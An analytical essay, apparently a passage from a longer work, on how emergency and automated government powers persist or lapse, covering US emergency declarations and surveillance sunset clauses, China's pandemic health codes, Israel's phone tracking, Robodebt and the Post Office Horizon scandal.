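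The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. The House of Representatives then passed a resolution overruling the judge, as immigration law permitted. The court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. The House resolution met neither condition. The National Emergencies Act had let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses but does not go to the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

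This made emergencies much harder to end. With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency under the original act. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if everyone else in Congress opposes it.

In February 2019, after Congress refused Donald Trump money for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes the declaration as a way around the refusal, because it unlocked military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 wording, those votes would have ended it that day. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Joe Biden ended the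 emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in 2025.

Congress has ended only one of the 91 emergencies, the one for Covid-19, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023. He had already planned to end that emergency the following month.

Opponents of an emergency may not get a vote on ending it, even though the National Emergencies Act sets a timetable meant to bring such resolutions to the floor quickly. In March 2025 the House majority stopped that timetable for resolutions against Trump's first tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days.

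### The tariff ruling

Courts took back one large power that Congress had been unable to take back itself. In 2025 Trump relied on the 1977 economic powers act to put tariffs on goods from almost every country, citing drug smuggling and trade deficits as emergencies. Importers and several states sued, and the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May. A federal appeals court agreed in August. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include taxing them.

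At the hearing the previous November, Justice Neil Gorsuch had called the arrangement a "one-way ratchet" and asked how Congress could take back such a power after handing it over, since the president would veto the attempt.

The ruling limited what a president can do under an emergency but left the emergencies in place. Trump ended the tariffs by an order of the same date, but he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year on 24 March, according to the Brennan Center's table. If a later Congress or court widens the powers that come with such a declaration, this one will still be available.

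### Surveillance powers that expire

A sunset clause puts the burden of passing a new law on a power's supporters instead of its opponents. Two surveillance powers show what such deadlines can achieve. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations under secret court orders. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant.

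| Expiry date | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Section 215 | Renewed in March 2006 with added safeguards |
| December 2009 | Section 215 | Renewed several times, unchanged, until 2015 |
| June 2015 | Section 215 | Lapsed briefly, then renewed without bulk collection of phone records |
| March 2020 | Section 215 | Lapsed and not renewed |
| December 2012 | Section 702 | Renewed for five years, unchanged |
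| December 2017 | Section 702 | Renewed in January 2018 for six years, with small changes |
| December 2023 | Section 702 | Extended, then renewed in April 2024 for two years, with changes |
| April 2026 | Section 702 | Extended twice, then lapsed in June |

Congress never voted to repeal either power. It amended them several times, and each finally lapsed because the two houses could not agree on a bill. Congress has also removed some sunset clauses. The Patriot Act put an expiry date on 16 provisions, and the 2006 renewal made 14 of them permanent.

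A deadline prompts a real review only if legislators know what the power does. From 2006 the National Security Agency relied on Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The programme was secret, and many of the legislators who renewed the section in 2010 and 2011 did not understand its scale. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. By the next deadline, in 2015, an appeals court had ruled that the section did not permit bulk collection, and Congress ended the practice. Earlier deadlines had little effect, but in 2015 supporters of the power needed the votes of opponents who now knew how it was being used.

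In 2020 both houses voted to renew Section 215, but in different forms. The Senate had added protections for people under surveillance, Trump threatened a veto, and the House gave up on the bill, so the section lapsed. A year earlier, majorities in both houses had voted to end the border emergency, but it continued. In each case the default took effect because Congress failed to enact a change. The lapse of Section 215 had limited practical effect, since the government could keep using it for investigations that had already begun, and the phone-records programme had stopped in 2019.

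### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 matters far more to the agencies. It covers nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it. The Section 702 database also holds messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Campaigners at the Electronic Privacy Information Center say that a temporary counterterrorism power is now used in drug and cybersecurity investigations too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026).

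In April 2026 House leaders tried to renew the section for five years and then for 18 months, but lost both votes. Congress then extended it to the end of the month, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported. The House later passed a three-year renewal with criminal penalties for deliberate misuse, but the Senate would not accept the attached ban on a central bank digital currency. A second short extension ran to 12 June.

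The final dispute was over who would control the power. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support an extension unless Trump reversed the choice, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218. An expiry date can therefore let a legislature respond to a change in who holds a power, even if it did not foresee the change when it granted the power.

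Collection continued after the lapse. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its latest approval is valid until 17 March 2027 even if the statute is not in force. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, as Goitein explained in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had warned that a lapse would be "devastating". In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, though he feared that companies might stop complying, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

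The lapse changed the bargaining. In April, Senator Ron Wyden, who wants tighter limits, preferred a short extension because he thought expiry would make reform less likely (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension*, 2026). By November, after Democrats had won both houses in the midterm elections, he said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Supporters of the programme were now in a hurry. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted a renewal before the new Congress met because a later one would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

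One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which legislators are reluctant to reject. That would weaken the sunset clause, since a member who opposed warrantless searches would have to vote against the whole defence bill to stop them. Congress had not renewed the section by 20 November. In December the defence bill was in doubt because of disagreements over its cost and the war with Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

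### The case that emergency powers recede

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet argument that every crisis leaves Americans with permanently fewer liberties. They point out that American governments have repeatedly restricted liberties in wartime and relaxed the restrictions afterwards. Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus did not outlast the Civil War era, and Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 two years after the armistice. If the ratchet argument were right, Americans would have very few liberties by now, yet in most respects they have more than in 1800.

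Posner and Vermeule also argue that the ratchet lacks a mechanism. Voters, legislators and judges who accept a measure because of a threat have no obvious reason to keep supporting it once the threat has gone. Judges can limit a wartime precedent to wartime. If a measure does survive, that may be because people learned from the crisis that it works, in which case its survival is not a sign of failure.

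Posner and Vermeule's history is persuasive about the use of powers, but legal authority often lasts longer than its use. The government closed the last camp for Japanese Americans in 1946, but the executive order behind the camps remained in place until Gerald Ford rescinded it in 1976. Posner and Vermeule could answer that a dormant power does no harm, and that a legislature would grant it again in a real crisis anyway. But a dormant power matters because its holder no longer has to persuade anyone. In the case of the border wall, Congress considered the president's request and refused it, and an existing statute let him go ahead.

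The veto also helps explain how emergency powers can persist, at least when a president holds them. A president who wants to keep a power needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto, even if voters are rational and agencies are not self-serving. Posner and Vermeule's argument fits Section 215 much better, because the provision's supporters needed a new majority for each renewal and eventually failed to get one.

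### Who has to act

Less direct evidence from other countries suggests that the design of emergency rules matters. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), Christian Bjørnskov and the economist Stefan Voigt compared constitutions by who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, how long it lasts and what powers it brings. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. In related work, they found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had not expected this, and suggest that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, the finding is a correlation, and countries with strong executives may also have weaker public services.

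South Africa's constitution puts the burden on those who want an emergency to continue. A declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last at most three months. The first needs a majority of members, and each later one needs 60%.

| Arrangement | Who must act for the power to continue | Who must act for it to end |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency, 1976 rules | The president, once a year | The president, or a majority of both houses |
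| US emergency since *Chadha* | The president, once a year | The president, or two-thirds of both houses after a veto |
| Section 215 | Both houses and the president | Nobody |
| Section 702 | Both houses and the president | Nobody, but collection runs until the court's approval expires |
| South African emergency | The National Assembly, with 60% after the first extension | Nobody |

The US emergency rules and the surveillance laws all have expiry dates, but an expiry date constrains a power much more when someone other than its holder decides whether to renew it. Strict emergency rules can also push a government towards other laws. During the pandemic, South Africa's government avoided declaring an emergency and instead used a disaster law that a minister could extend month by month without a vote.

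A drawback of automatic expiry is that a legislature may let a useful power lapse over an unrelated quarrel. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called it irresponsible to accept a risk that Congress could have avoided, though he did not think the Section 702 lapse was a disaster. The court's approval reduced that risk by letting collection continue for nine months, but it also removed most of the pressure to settle the dispute before the deadline.

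In March 2019, Senator Mike Lee proposed a bill under which an emergency declaration would end after 30 days unless both houses voted to extend it. A president would then need majorities in both houses to keep an emergency going, rather than a third of one house to sustain a veto of a resolution ending it. If the rule had been in force that year, the border emergency would have expired on 17 March, three days after the Senate voted against it.

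## Pandemic health codes in China and phone tracking in Israel

An American president who declares an emergency still chooses how to use each power that comes with it. But in early 2020, China and Israel set up emergency systems in which software made most of the decisions about individual people. China's health codes gave people a colour on their phones that determined whether they could enter a building. In Israel, the domestic security service searched phone records for anyone who had been near a coronavirus patient, and the health ministry ordered those people by text message to stay at home. Very different institutions ended Israel's tracking in 2021 and most Chinese code checks in December 2022.

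### What a health code did

The rival technology companies Alibaba and Tencent launched health codes in their home cities of Hangzhou and Shenzhen in February 2020. Competition between them and support from local governments spread the codes quickly across the country, according to *China's Novel Health Tracker*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most cities ran their own system, and city, provincial and national versions often operated side by side but did not always work together. TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) mentions a reporter who returned to Beijing and had to replace the city's app with a district's.

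Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, pieced together how the codes worked from national standards, press reports and interviews with 38 residents. The standards called for four kinds of data:

- personal details, such as name, identity card number and phone number
- the day's health, including temperature, symptoms and contact with high-risk people
- places visited
- health records such as test results

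Users supplied much of this information themselves by answering a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Some cities required daily updates, and Shanghai also asked for facial recognition data.

The system then returned one of three colours. Green allowed a person to move around, yellow generally meant seven days of quarantine, and red meant fourteen (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The meanings varied by place. In Wuhan in April 2020, red covered people who had a confirmed infection or had a fever and were waiting for a diagnosis, while yellow covered contacts who had not finished a two-week quarantine (Medical Xpress, 2020).

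Supermarket staff, office guards, property managers and neighbourhood officials enforced the colours at entrances, letting in people with green codes and stopping and reporting the others. At some entrances visitors also had to scan a posted code, which logged the visit and retrieved their current colour. Older neighbourhoods had no gates, so officials built them. One community worker told Liu that she had to close off her estate with iron fences, which residents kept breaking or jumping over.

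A guard checking health codes at an entrance saw the colour of each code but not the reason for it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the guard kept formal authority over who entered, while whoever set the colour held real authority.

### The rules behind the colour

Hangzhou's deputy party chief listed the inputs in general terms as a person's own health declaration, travel history and close contacts, according to South China Morning Post's *How big data is dividing the public in China's coronavirus fight*. But the authorities never explained in detail how the system turned these inputs into a colour, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. It is unclear how much each input counted, how close a contact had to be, or how often an official set the colour by hand.

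A New York Times investigation, carried by the Irish Times as *Coronavirus*, described people who had to isolate without knowing why. Because the rules were secret, these people could not show that the system had misapplied them, and outsiders could not work out how often it did. The investigation also analysed the code of one version of the system and found that it appeared to share information with the police, though what they did with it is unknown.

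### New uses for the codes

Function creep means using a system or its data for purposes other than the one it was approved for. In May 2020 Hangzhou officials were already exploring such a use, a "personal health index" that would rank residents. A mock-up gave points for exercise and sleep and deducted them for smoking and drinking. The idea drew heavy criticism online, and the city did not introduce the index. That September Suzhou tried out a "civility code", which scored residents on matters such as traffic offences and volunteering. It also drew criticism, and the city ended the trial within days.

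The use that did go ahead was covert. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings, and some travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Several said their codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station (Luo, 2022). The city's party discipline commission found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* names the two senior members of the city's pandemic command who made the decision and reports that three other officials carried it out. The commission announced punishments less than a week after announcing its inquiry, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*.

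Three weeks later, more depositors found their codes had turned red. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), many of the codes turned green as soon as their owners called the city's service hotline, which led to more speculation about who was setting the codes.

In the June case, officials picked the colour themselves; the software had not misjudged anyone's risk of infection. Guards across the city enforced the red codes because they could not tell a medical one from a political one. Without the codes, the city would have needed police to find and stop more than a thousand people. These episodes give mixed evidence on function creep. Public criticism stopped two open proposals, and the party punished officials for the secret use after depositors exposed it. But the punishments did not remove officials' ability to turn a code red.

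### China switches off the checks

On 7 December 2022 the central government ended most health code checks in one step, telling local authorities to ask for codes only in places such as hospitals, care homes, nurseries and schools. Crowds in several cities had protested against lockdowns less than two weeks earlier, and the Omicron variant was spreading faster than the controls could contain it. A separate national app, which used phone-network data to list where users had travelled, went offline on 13 December, and the state telecoms companies said they would delete its data.

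Local governments ran the health codes, so they decided what to keep. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion items of personal data gathered during the pandemic. Shanghai kept its code, which residents use for services such as public transport and medical visits. This reuse was easy because the codes were built into apps that already offered city services. The pandemic had made those apps indispensable to everyday life, according to DigiChina's *China's COVID Apps*.

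A health code used to pay bus fares does not keep anyone at home, but keeping the software in use makes it easier to bring back the power to confine people. In 2020, local officials had to persuade residents to register and teach guards what to check. A city that has kept its code in daily use would have much less of that work to do.

### From a phone record to a quarantine order

Israel could trace contacts without asking people to install anything. For nearly two decades its security service, the Shin Bet, had collected records of the location, calls and messages of every phone in the country, though not the content of conversations. According to *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021), the public learned of this database, called "the Tool", only after the service began using it for contact tracing.

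The Supreme Court of Israel set out the procedure in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020):

1. After a positive test, the health ministry sent the service the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis.
2. The service reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and looked for people who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. Close meant within two metres.
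3. It sent the ministry those people's names and phone numbers, with the date and place of each exposure.
4. The ministry texted each of them to isolate for 14 days.

Government lawyers told the court that the location tracking was largely automatic. People could appeal but had to stay in isolation until they received an answer, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021).

The two-metre standard was hard to meet with phone-location data. The Tool worked especially poorly indoors, where one patient could send a whole apartment building into quarantine, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021).

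### How often the Tool was right

By 3 August 2020 the service had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 (about 3.5%) tested positive, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, a government audit conducted while the programme was running. The service later reported an improvement to 4.6%. The figure was about 24% among contacts whom health workers found by interviewing patients.

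These figures are hit rates, and a low hit rate does not necessarily mean a high error rate. If 100 people sit close to a patient for half an hour and four catch the virus, a tracker that correctly identifies all 100 will have a hit rate of only 4%. The interviewers' hit rate also overstates how well they traced contacts. In a companion report, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*, auditors checked 76 interview files from Jerusalem and found that 22 listed only relatives or nobody. People who live with a patient are more likely to catch the virus than strangers on a bus, so a list of relatives will have a high hit rate even if it misses everyone else.

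The health ministry's own totals, which Israel Hayom reported in January 2021, show a smaller gap.

| Since July 2020 | Sent into quarantine | Found to be infected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tracking | 950,000 | 46,000 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary contact tracing | about 900,000 | 63,000 | 7.0% |

On these numbers, phone tracking quarantined about 21 people for each infection it found, compared with about 14 for ordinary tracing. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, disputed the ministry's count. She concluded from official data that phone tracking had found far fewer infected people than contact tracers had, and estimated that it had put at least 100,000 people in quarantine by mistake.

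Appeals are closer to a direct measure of error. Between 1 July and 26 August 2020, the ministry accepted about 62% of objections to quarantine orders, rejected about 13%, and closed the rest for other reasons. But the figures also include orders based on interviews, and people with a strong case are more likely to object. Supreme Court judges later noted that about 40% of the messages were found to be unjustified when examined. If officials mainly examined messages that people had contested, the unjustified share of all messages would be lower.

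Among the contacts the Tool identified, 17,719 were infected, a number equal to 28.5% of the patients whose details the ministry had sent. The number of infections that nobody else would have found is more relevant to a decision to switch it off. By December 2020 phone tracking alone accounted for 7% of detected cases, according to Intelligence Ministry figures in Lincoln Daily News. The news agency AFP reported a claim by the deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, that the service had saved 500 lives.

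### Six legal stages

| Period | Legal basis | How the stage ended |
|---|---|---|
| From about 8 March 2020 | None | The government issued regulations a week later |
| Mid-March 2020 | Emergency regulations | A cabinet decision with parliamentary approval replaced them |
| Late March to June 2020 | Cabinet decision under the 2002 security service law | The court required a statute for longer use, and tracking paused on 8 June |
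| July 2020 to March 2021 | Temporary law | The court narrowed its use |
| March to July 2021 | The same law, mainly for patients who would not cooperate | The law expired |
| Late November to 2 December 2021 | Emergency regulations for the Omicron variant | They expired after five days |

The court intervened within days. Israel had just held an election, and the new parliament, the Knesset, had no committees to supervise the service. On 19 March the judges ordered the tracking to stop at noon on 24 March unless the Knesset had set up oversight committees by then. The Knesset set them up on 24 March.

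At a public committee hearing on 26 March, health officials could not say when they would stop needing the Tool. They expected to need it as long as contacts had to isolate at home, and said lifting restrictions would make it even more necessary. This reasoning would justify the tracking whether the epidemic was getting worse or better.

In its April judgment, the court accepted that the emergency had justified a cabinet decision, because passing a law would have taken too long. But it held that this justification weakened with time, and that the government needed a temporary law from the Knesset to continue past the end of April. The police had also been checking phone locations to see whether people in quarantine were at home. That power ended at this point, when the government dropped its bill on the subject and let the regulations lapse.

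The Knesset passed the contact-tracing law in July 2020, after infections had risen again. The law had many safeguards. The government could authorise tracking for at most 21 days at a time, only if there was no suitable alternative, and only while there were more than 200 new cases a day. It also had to promote a civilian alternative, such as an app. In practice, Verfassungsblog notes, the government renewed its authorisation almost automatically. The law's expiry date also failed to end the emergency power at first. The law was due to lapse on 23 January 2021, but the Knesset had dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget. To prevent gaps in the law during elections, a constitutional rule automatically extends laws that would expire around a dissolution, so the power continued without a vote.

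On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the programme by six votes to one. It left the law in place but found that the government was using it far too broadly. From 14 March the service could track only patients who refused to cooperate with contact tracers, according to NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021). The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, one of the petitioners, says the service could also track patients who could not remember whom they had met (ACRI, 2021). Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that the judges feared a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent.

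The government brought the Tool back in late November 2021, within days of the first reports of Omicron. The new regulations were narrower, covering only people with a confirmed or suspected case of the new variant, and only the seven days before diagnosis. Ynetnews reported that Matanyahu Englman, the State Comptroller, objected that the earlier tracking had sent many people into isolation unnecessarily. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected a petition against the regulations on 2 December, because they were narrow and would last only five days. The government announced the same day that it would let them expire at midnight. Officials gave professional reasons for the decision, but Cahane attributes it to opposition from Knesset members of several parties, who would probably have defeated the bill needed to continue the tracking.

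As in the American cases, the power continued while ministers could renew it themselves and lapsed once they needed a new law.

### Why Israel could do without the Tool

The Tool became easier to give up during the programme because Israel hired people to do the same job. In September 2020 it had one contact tracer for every 9,000 residents, compared with one for every 4,000 in Germany. By November it employed about 3,000 interviewers, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021). The share of interviews that identified no contacts fell from 11% in mid-September to 1% at the end of November. The judges cited the stronger interviewing service when they limited the Tool in March 2021.

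The civilian app did much worse. In one week of summer 2020, more people removed it (74,000) than downloaded it (71,600). Verfassungsblog argues that having the Tool made the government less motivated to develop alternatives. The app's failure fits that argument, but the rapid growth in interviewing does not.

The Shin Bet was also an unusual delegate because its leaders were reluctant to take on the work, whereas Niskanen's theory predicts that a bureau will welcome a larger task. The State Comptroller found that the work had disrupted one of the service's departments and exposed some of its capabilities. The agency with the most technical knowledge of the programme therefore had reasons to want it to end, and the pressure to continue came mainly from ministers and health officials.

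### Courts in one country, a policy change in the other

Israel's courts were slow and did not always help. ACRI and its partners brought several petitions, and the court dismissed one in July 2020 and another in August before accepting their arguments in March 2021. Hundreds of thousands of people went into quarantine in the meantime. But each petition made the government defend the programme in public, and the auditor's figures gave opponents evidence to use against it. China's health codes had no comparable oversight. They controlled daily movement for almost three years, and most code checks disappeared within days once the central government stopped trying to prevent all infections.

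China's withdrawal of its health codes affected far more people and happened much faster, but it depended on a decision by the same leadership that had relied on the codes. If that leadership wanted them back, no court or legislature would be likely to stop it. In Israel, a government has to win a vote to resume tracking for long, and in December 2021 the government could not get the votes it needed.

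Both cases count against the strong claim that emergency automation stays once installed. The restrictions on movement almost disappeared, a fuller retreat than Higgs's ratchet would suggest. But the pandemic made withdrawal easier than it might be in other emergencies. Vaccines reduced the need for tracing in Israel, and China's codes lost their main purpose when the policy changed, so neither government had to give up a system that was still doing a job it wanted done.

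The technical capacity proved harder to remove than the authority to use it for contact tracing. The Israeli rulings concerned only that use and left the Tool in place for counter-terrorism, so it still received records of the whole population. Weeks before Omicron appeared, the government had used the Tool in a drill for an imaginary new variant.

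## Robodebt and Horizon, two computer systems that decided who owed money

China and Israel adopted their tracking systems to fight an epidemic, and the course of the epidemic eventually gave them reasons to stop. A system that a government adopts to save money has no such natural end. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. In Britain, the Post Office used figures from Horizon, its accounting system, to prosecute its own branch managers for theft and fraud. Both systems produced debts that people did not owe, and the Australian government and the Post Office defended their systems for years. Australia stopped raising debts by Robodebt's method in November 2019, but British post offices were still using Horizon in 2026.

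### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in each fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The tax office, however, holds an annual figure from each employer. If that figure is higher than the sum of a person's reports, the government may have paid her too much. Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, asking employers for payroll records if necessary. The Department of Human Services began cutting out most of that work in a 2015 pilot, and then automated the process:

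1. The software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to the department.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to confirm or correct the annual figure. Some letters concerned income from as far back as 2010–11.
3. If she did not answer, or had no payslips to show when she had earned the money, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, or over a shorter period if the employer had given dates.
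4. It recalculated her benefit for each fortnight and added up the apparent overpayments.
5. The department demanded the total, and sent private debt collectors after many of those who did not pay.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit of 600 for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. She has earned 26,000 in the year, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above 100, the software concludes that each payment was too high by

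(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450.

Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of 5,850, although she owes nothing. The table compares her with two people who also earned 26,000 in the year and claimed benefit for 13 fortnights, but who broke the rules.

| Pattern of work | What the person owes | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for half the year, then claimed honestly | 0 | 5,850 |
| Earned 1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming | 5,850 | 5,850 |
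| Earned 2,000 a fortnight while claiming, hid it, and did not work in the other half | 7,800 | 5,850 |

The annual total alone is not enough to tell these three people apart. Averaging gives the correct result only for the person with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefit are especially likely to have gained or lost work during the year.

A person who wanted to dispute the result had to understand the agency's claim and find payslips that could be several years old. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, describes the welfare agency's debt calculations as printouts full of acronyms, laid out for the convenience of staff. The chapter contrasts this with Sweden's student welfare programme, where case officers explained differences in yearly income and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information. A mismatch in annual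 income can be a reasonable ground for questioning a recipient, but Robodebt used it to decide what the recipient owed whenever they could not supply better information.

### Why it lasted until 2019

The government introduced Robodebt as a budget measure and promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Once a budget includes such a sum, cancelling the measure leaves the same shortfall whether or not the debts are real. For example, if the A$1.7 billion were spread evenly over five years, a minister who stopped the scheme after two would have to find A$1.02 billion from other cuts or admit to a larger deficit. Later budgets expanded the scheme, so more of the government's plans depended on it. In its response to the public inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes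 Robodebt as a measure that Tony Abbott's government introduced, Malcolm Turnbull's expanded and Scott Morrison's defended "until the last minute".

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 and found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, that she was struck by how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". She was more dismayed by the "dishonesty and collusion" that hid the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

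Some people in the government knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked for legal advice on the proposal and was told in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, reached a similar conclusion in a draft for the Department of Social Services, which never had it finalised.

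People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, struck down debts based on averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. First-tier hearings were private, and each decision settled only that case. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which published its reasons, but it accepted its losses and went on averaging other people's incomes. It did so because accepting a loss over a A$4,000 debt meant giving up only A$4,000, while losing a public appeal would have put the whole A$1.7 billion at risk. *The Automated Welfare State* concludes that this kind of review failed because the government "gamed it", and puts the share of Robodebt errors that the tribunal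 corrected at 0.05%.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, did not end the scheme either. The commission found that public servants had engaged "in behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman", according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*.

It is hard to say how much of this persistence came from the booked savings, because officials also had their reputations to protect and the cost of admitting the error kept rising. The department eventually had to cancel or refund A$1.76 billion in debts from the scheme's four years. Admitting the error after one year would have exposed the government to roughly a quarter of that bill. Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets does not fit well here, since these officials were trying to deliver a cut. But his point about information does apply, because the people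 who knew most about the scheme's legality worked for the department that ran it.

### How it ended and what it cost

The government could no longer settle the question itself once recipients took it to the Federal Court. In the first test case, the department cancelled the claimant's debt before a judge could rule on it. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government that it could not defend averaging. In November it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone and conceded Amato's case.

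A class action launched the same year dealt with everybody else. Robodebt caught more than 440,000 people. The average debt was about A$4,000, and few of them could afford to spend that much on a lawyer. In Olson's terms, they were a large group whose members each had too little at stake to fight alone. The class action solved this by combining their claims. In 2020 the government agreed to reduce to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging, and in June Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). The government also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation.

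The royal commission then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, and the claimants appealed against the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that legal and administrative costs could bring this to A$548 million. The total bill of about A$2.4 billion exceeds the A$1.7 billion that the scheme was meant to save, but most of it is money that recipients never owed, which the department either returned or stopped demanding. Public spending on Robodebt is closer to the A$660 million in compensation and costs, plus whatever the department spent on running the scheme. The commission also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

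### Branch accounts as proof of debt

Most British post offices are small businesses run by subpostmasters, who are usually self-employed contractors and handle the Post Office's cash and stamps. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in its branches to record every transaction and calculate how much money each branch should hold. The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied and ran the system.

Suppose a customer pays in £1,500 and a software fault records the deposit twice. The till holds £1,500 more, but Horizon's total has risen by £3,000. When the subpostmaster counts the cash at the end of the accounting period, she finds an apparent shortfall of £1,500, and nothing on her screen explains it.

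Her contract made her responsible for losses caused by her own carelessness or error. The Post Office took this to mean she was liable for any shortfall she could not explain. To keep trading, she had to accept Horizon's figure and either make up the shortfall with her own money or agree to owe it. She risked a charge of false accounting if she altered the accounts to keep the branch open, and a charge of theft if she reported the shortfall. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, investigated the shortfall, claimed the money and took her to court.

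Courts wrongly convicted nearly 1,000 people based on Horizon's figures, and another 10,000 can claim compensation because the Post Office made them cover losses that never happened, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

In both countries, the institution that decided who owed money also collected it. False Robodebt debts counted towards the savings target, and subpostmasters who paid for shortfalls that did not exist gave their own money to the Post Office. Errors in the other direction would have shown up as losses, giving someone a reason to look for the cause.

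### The presumption that computers work correctly

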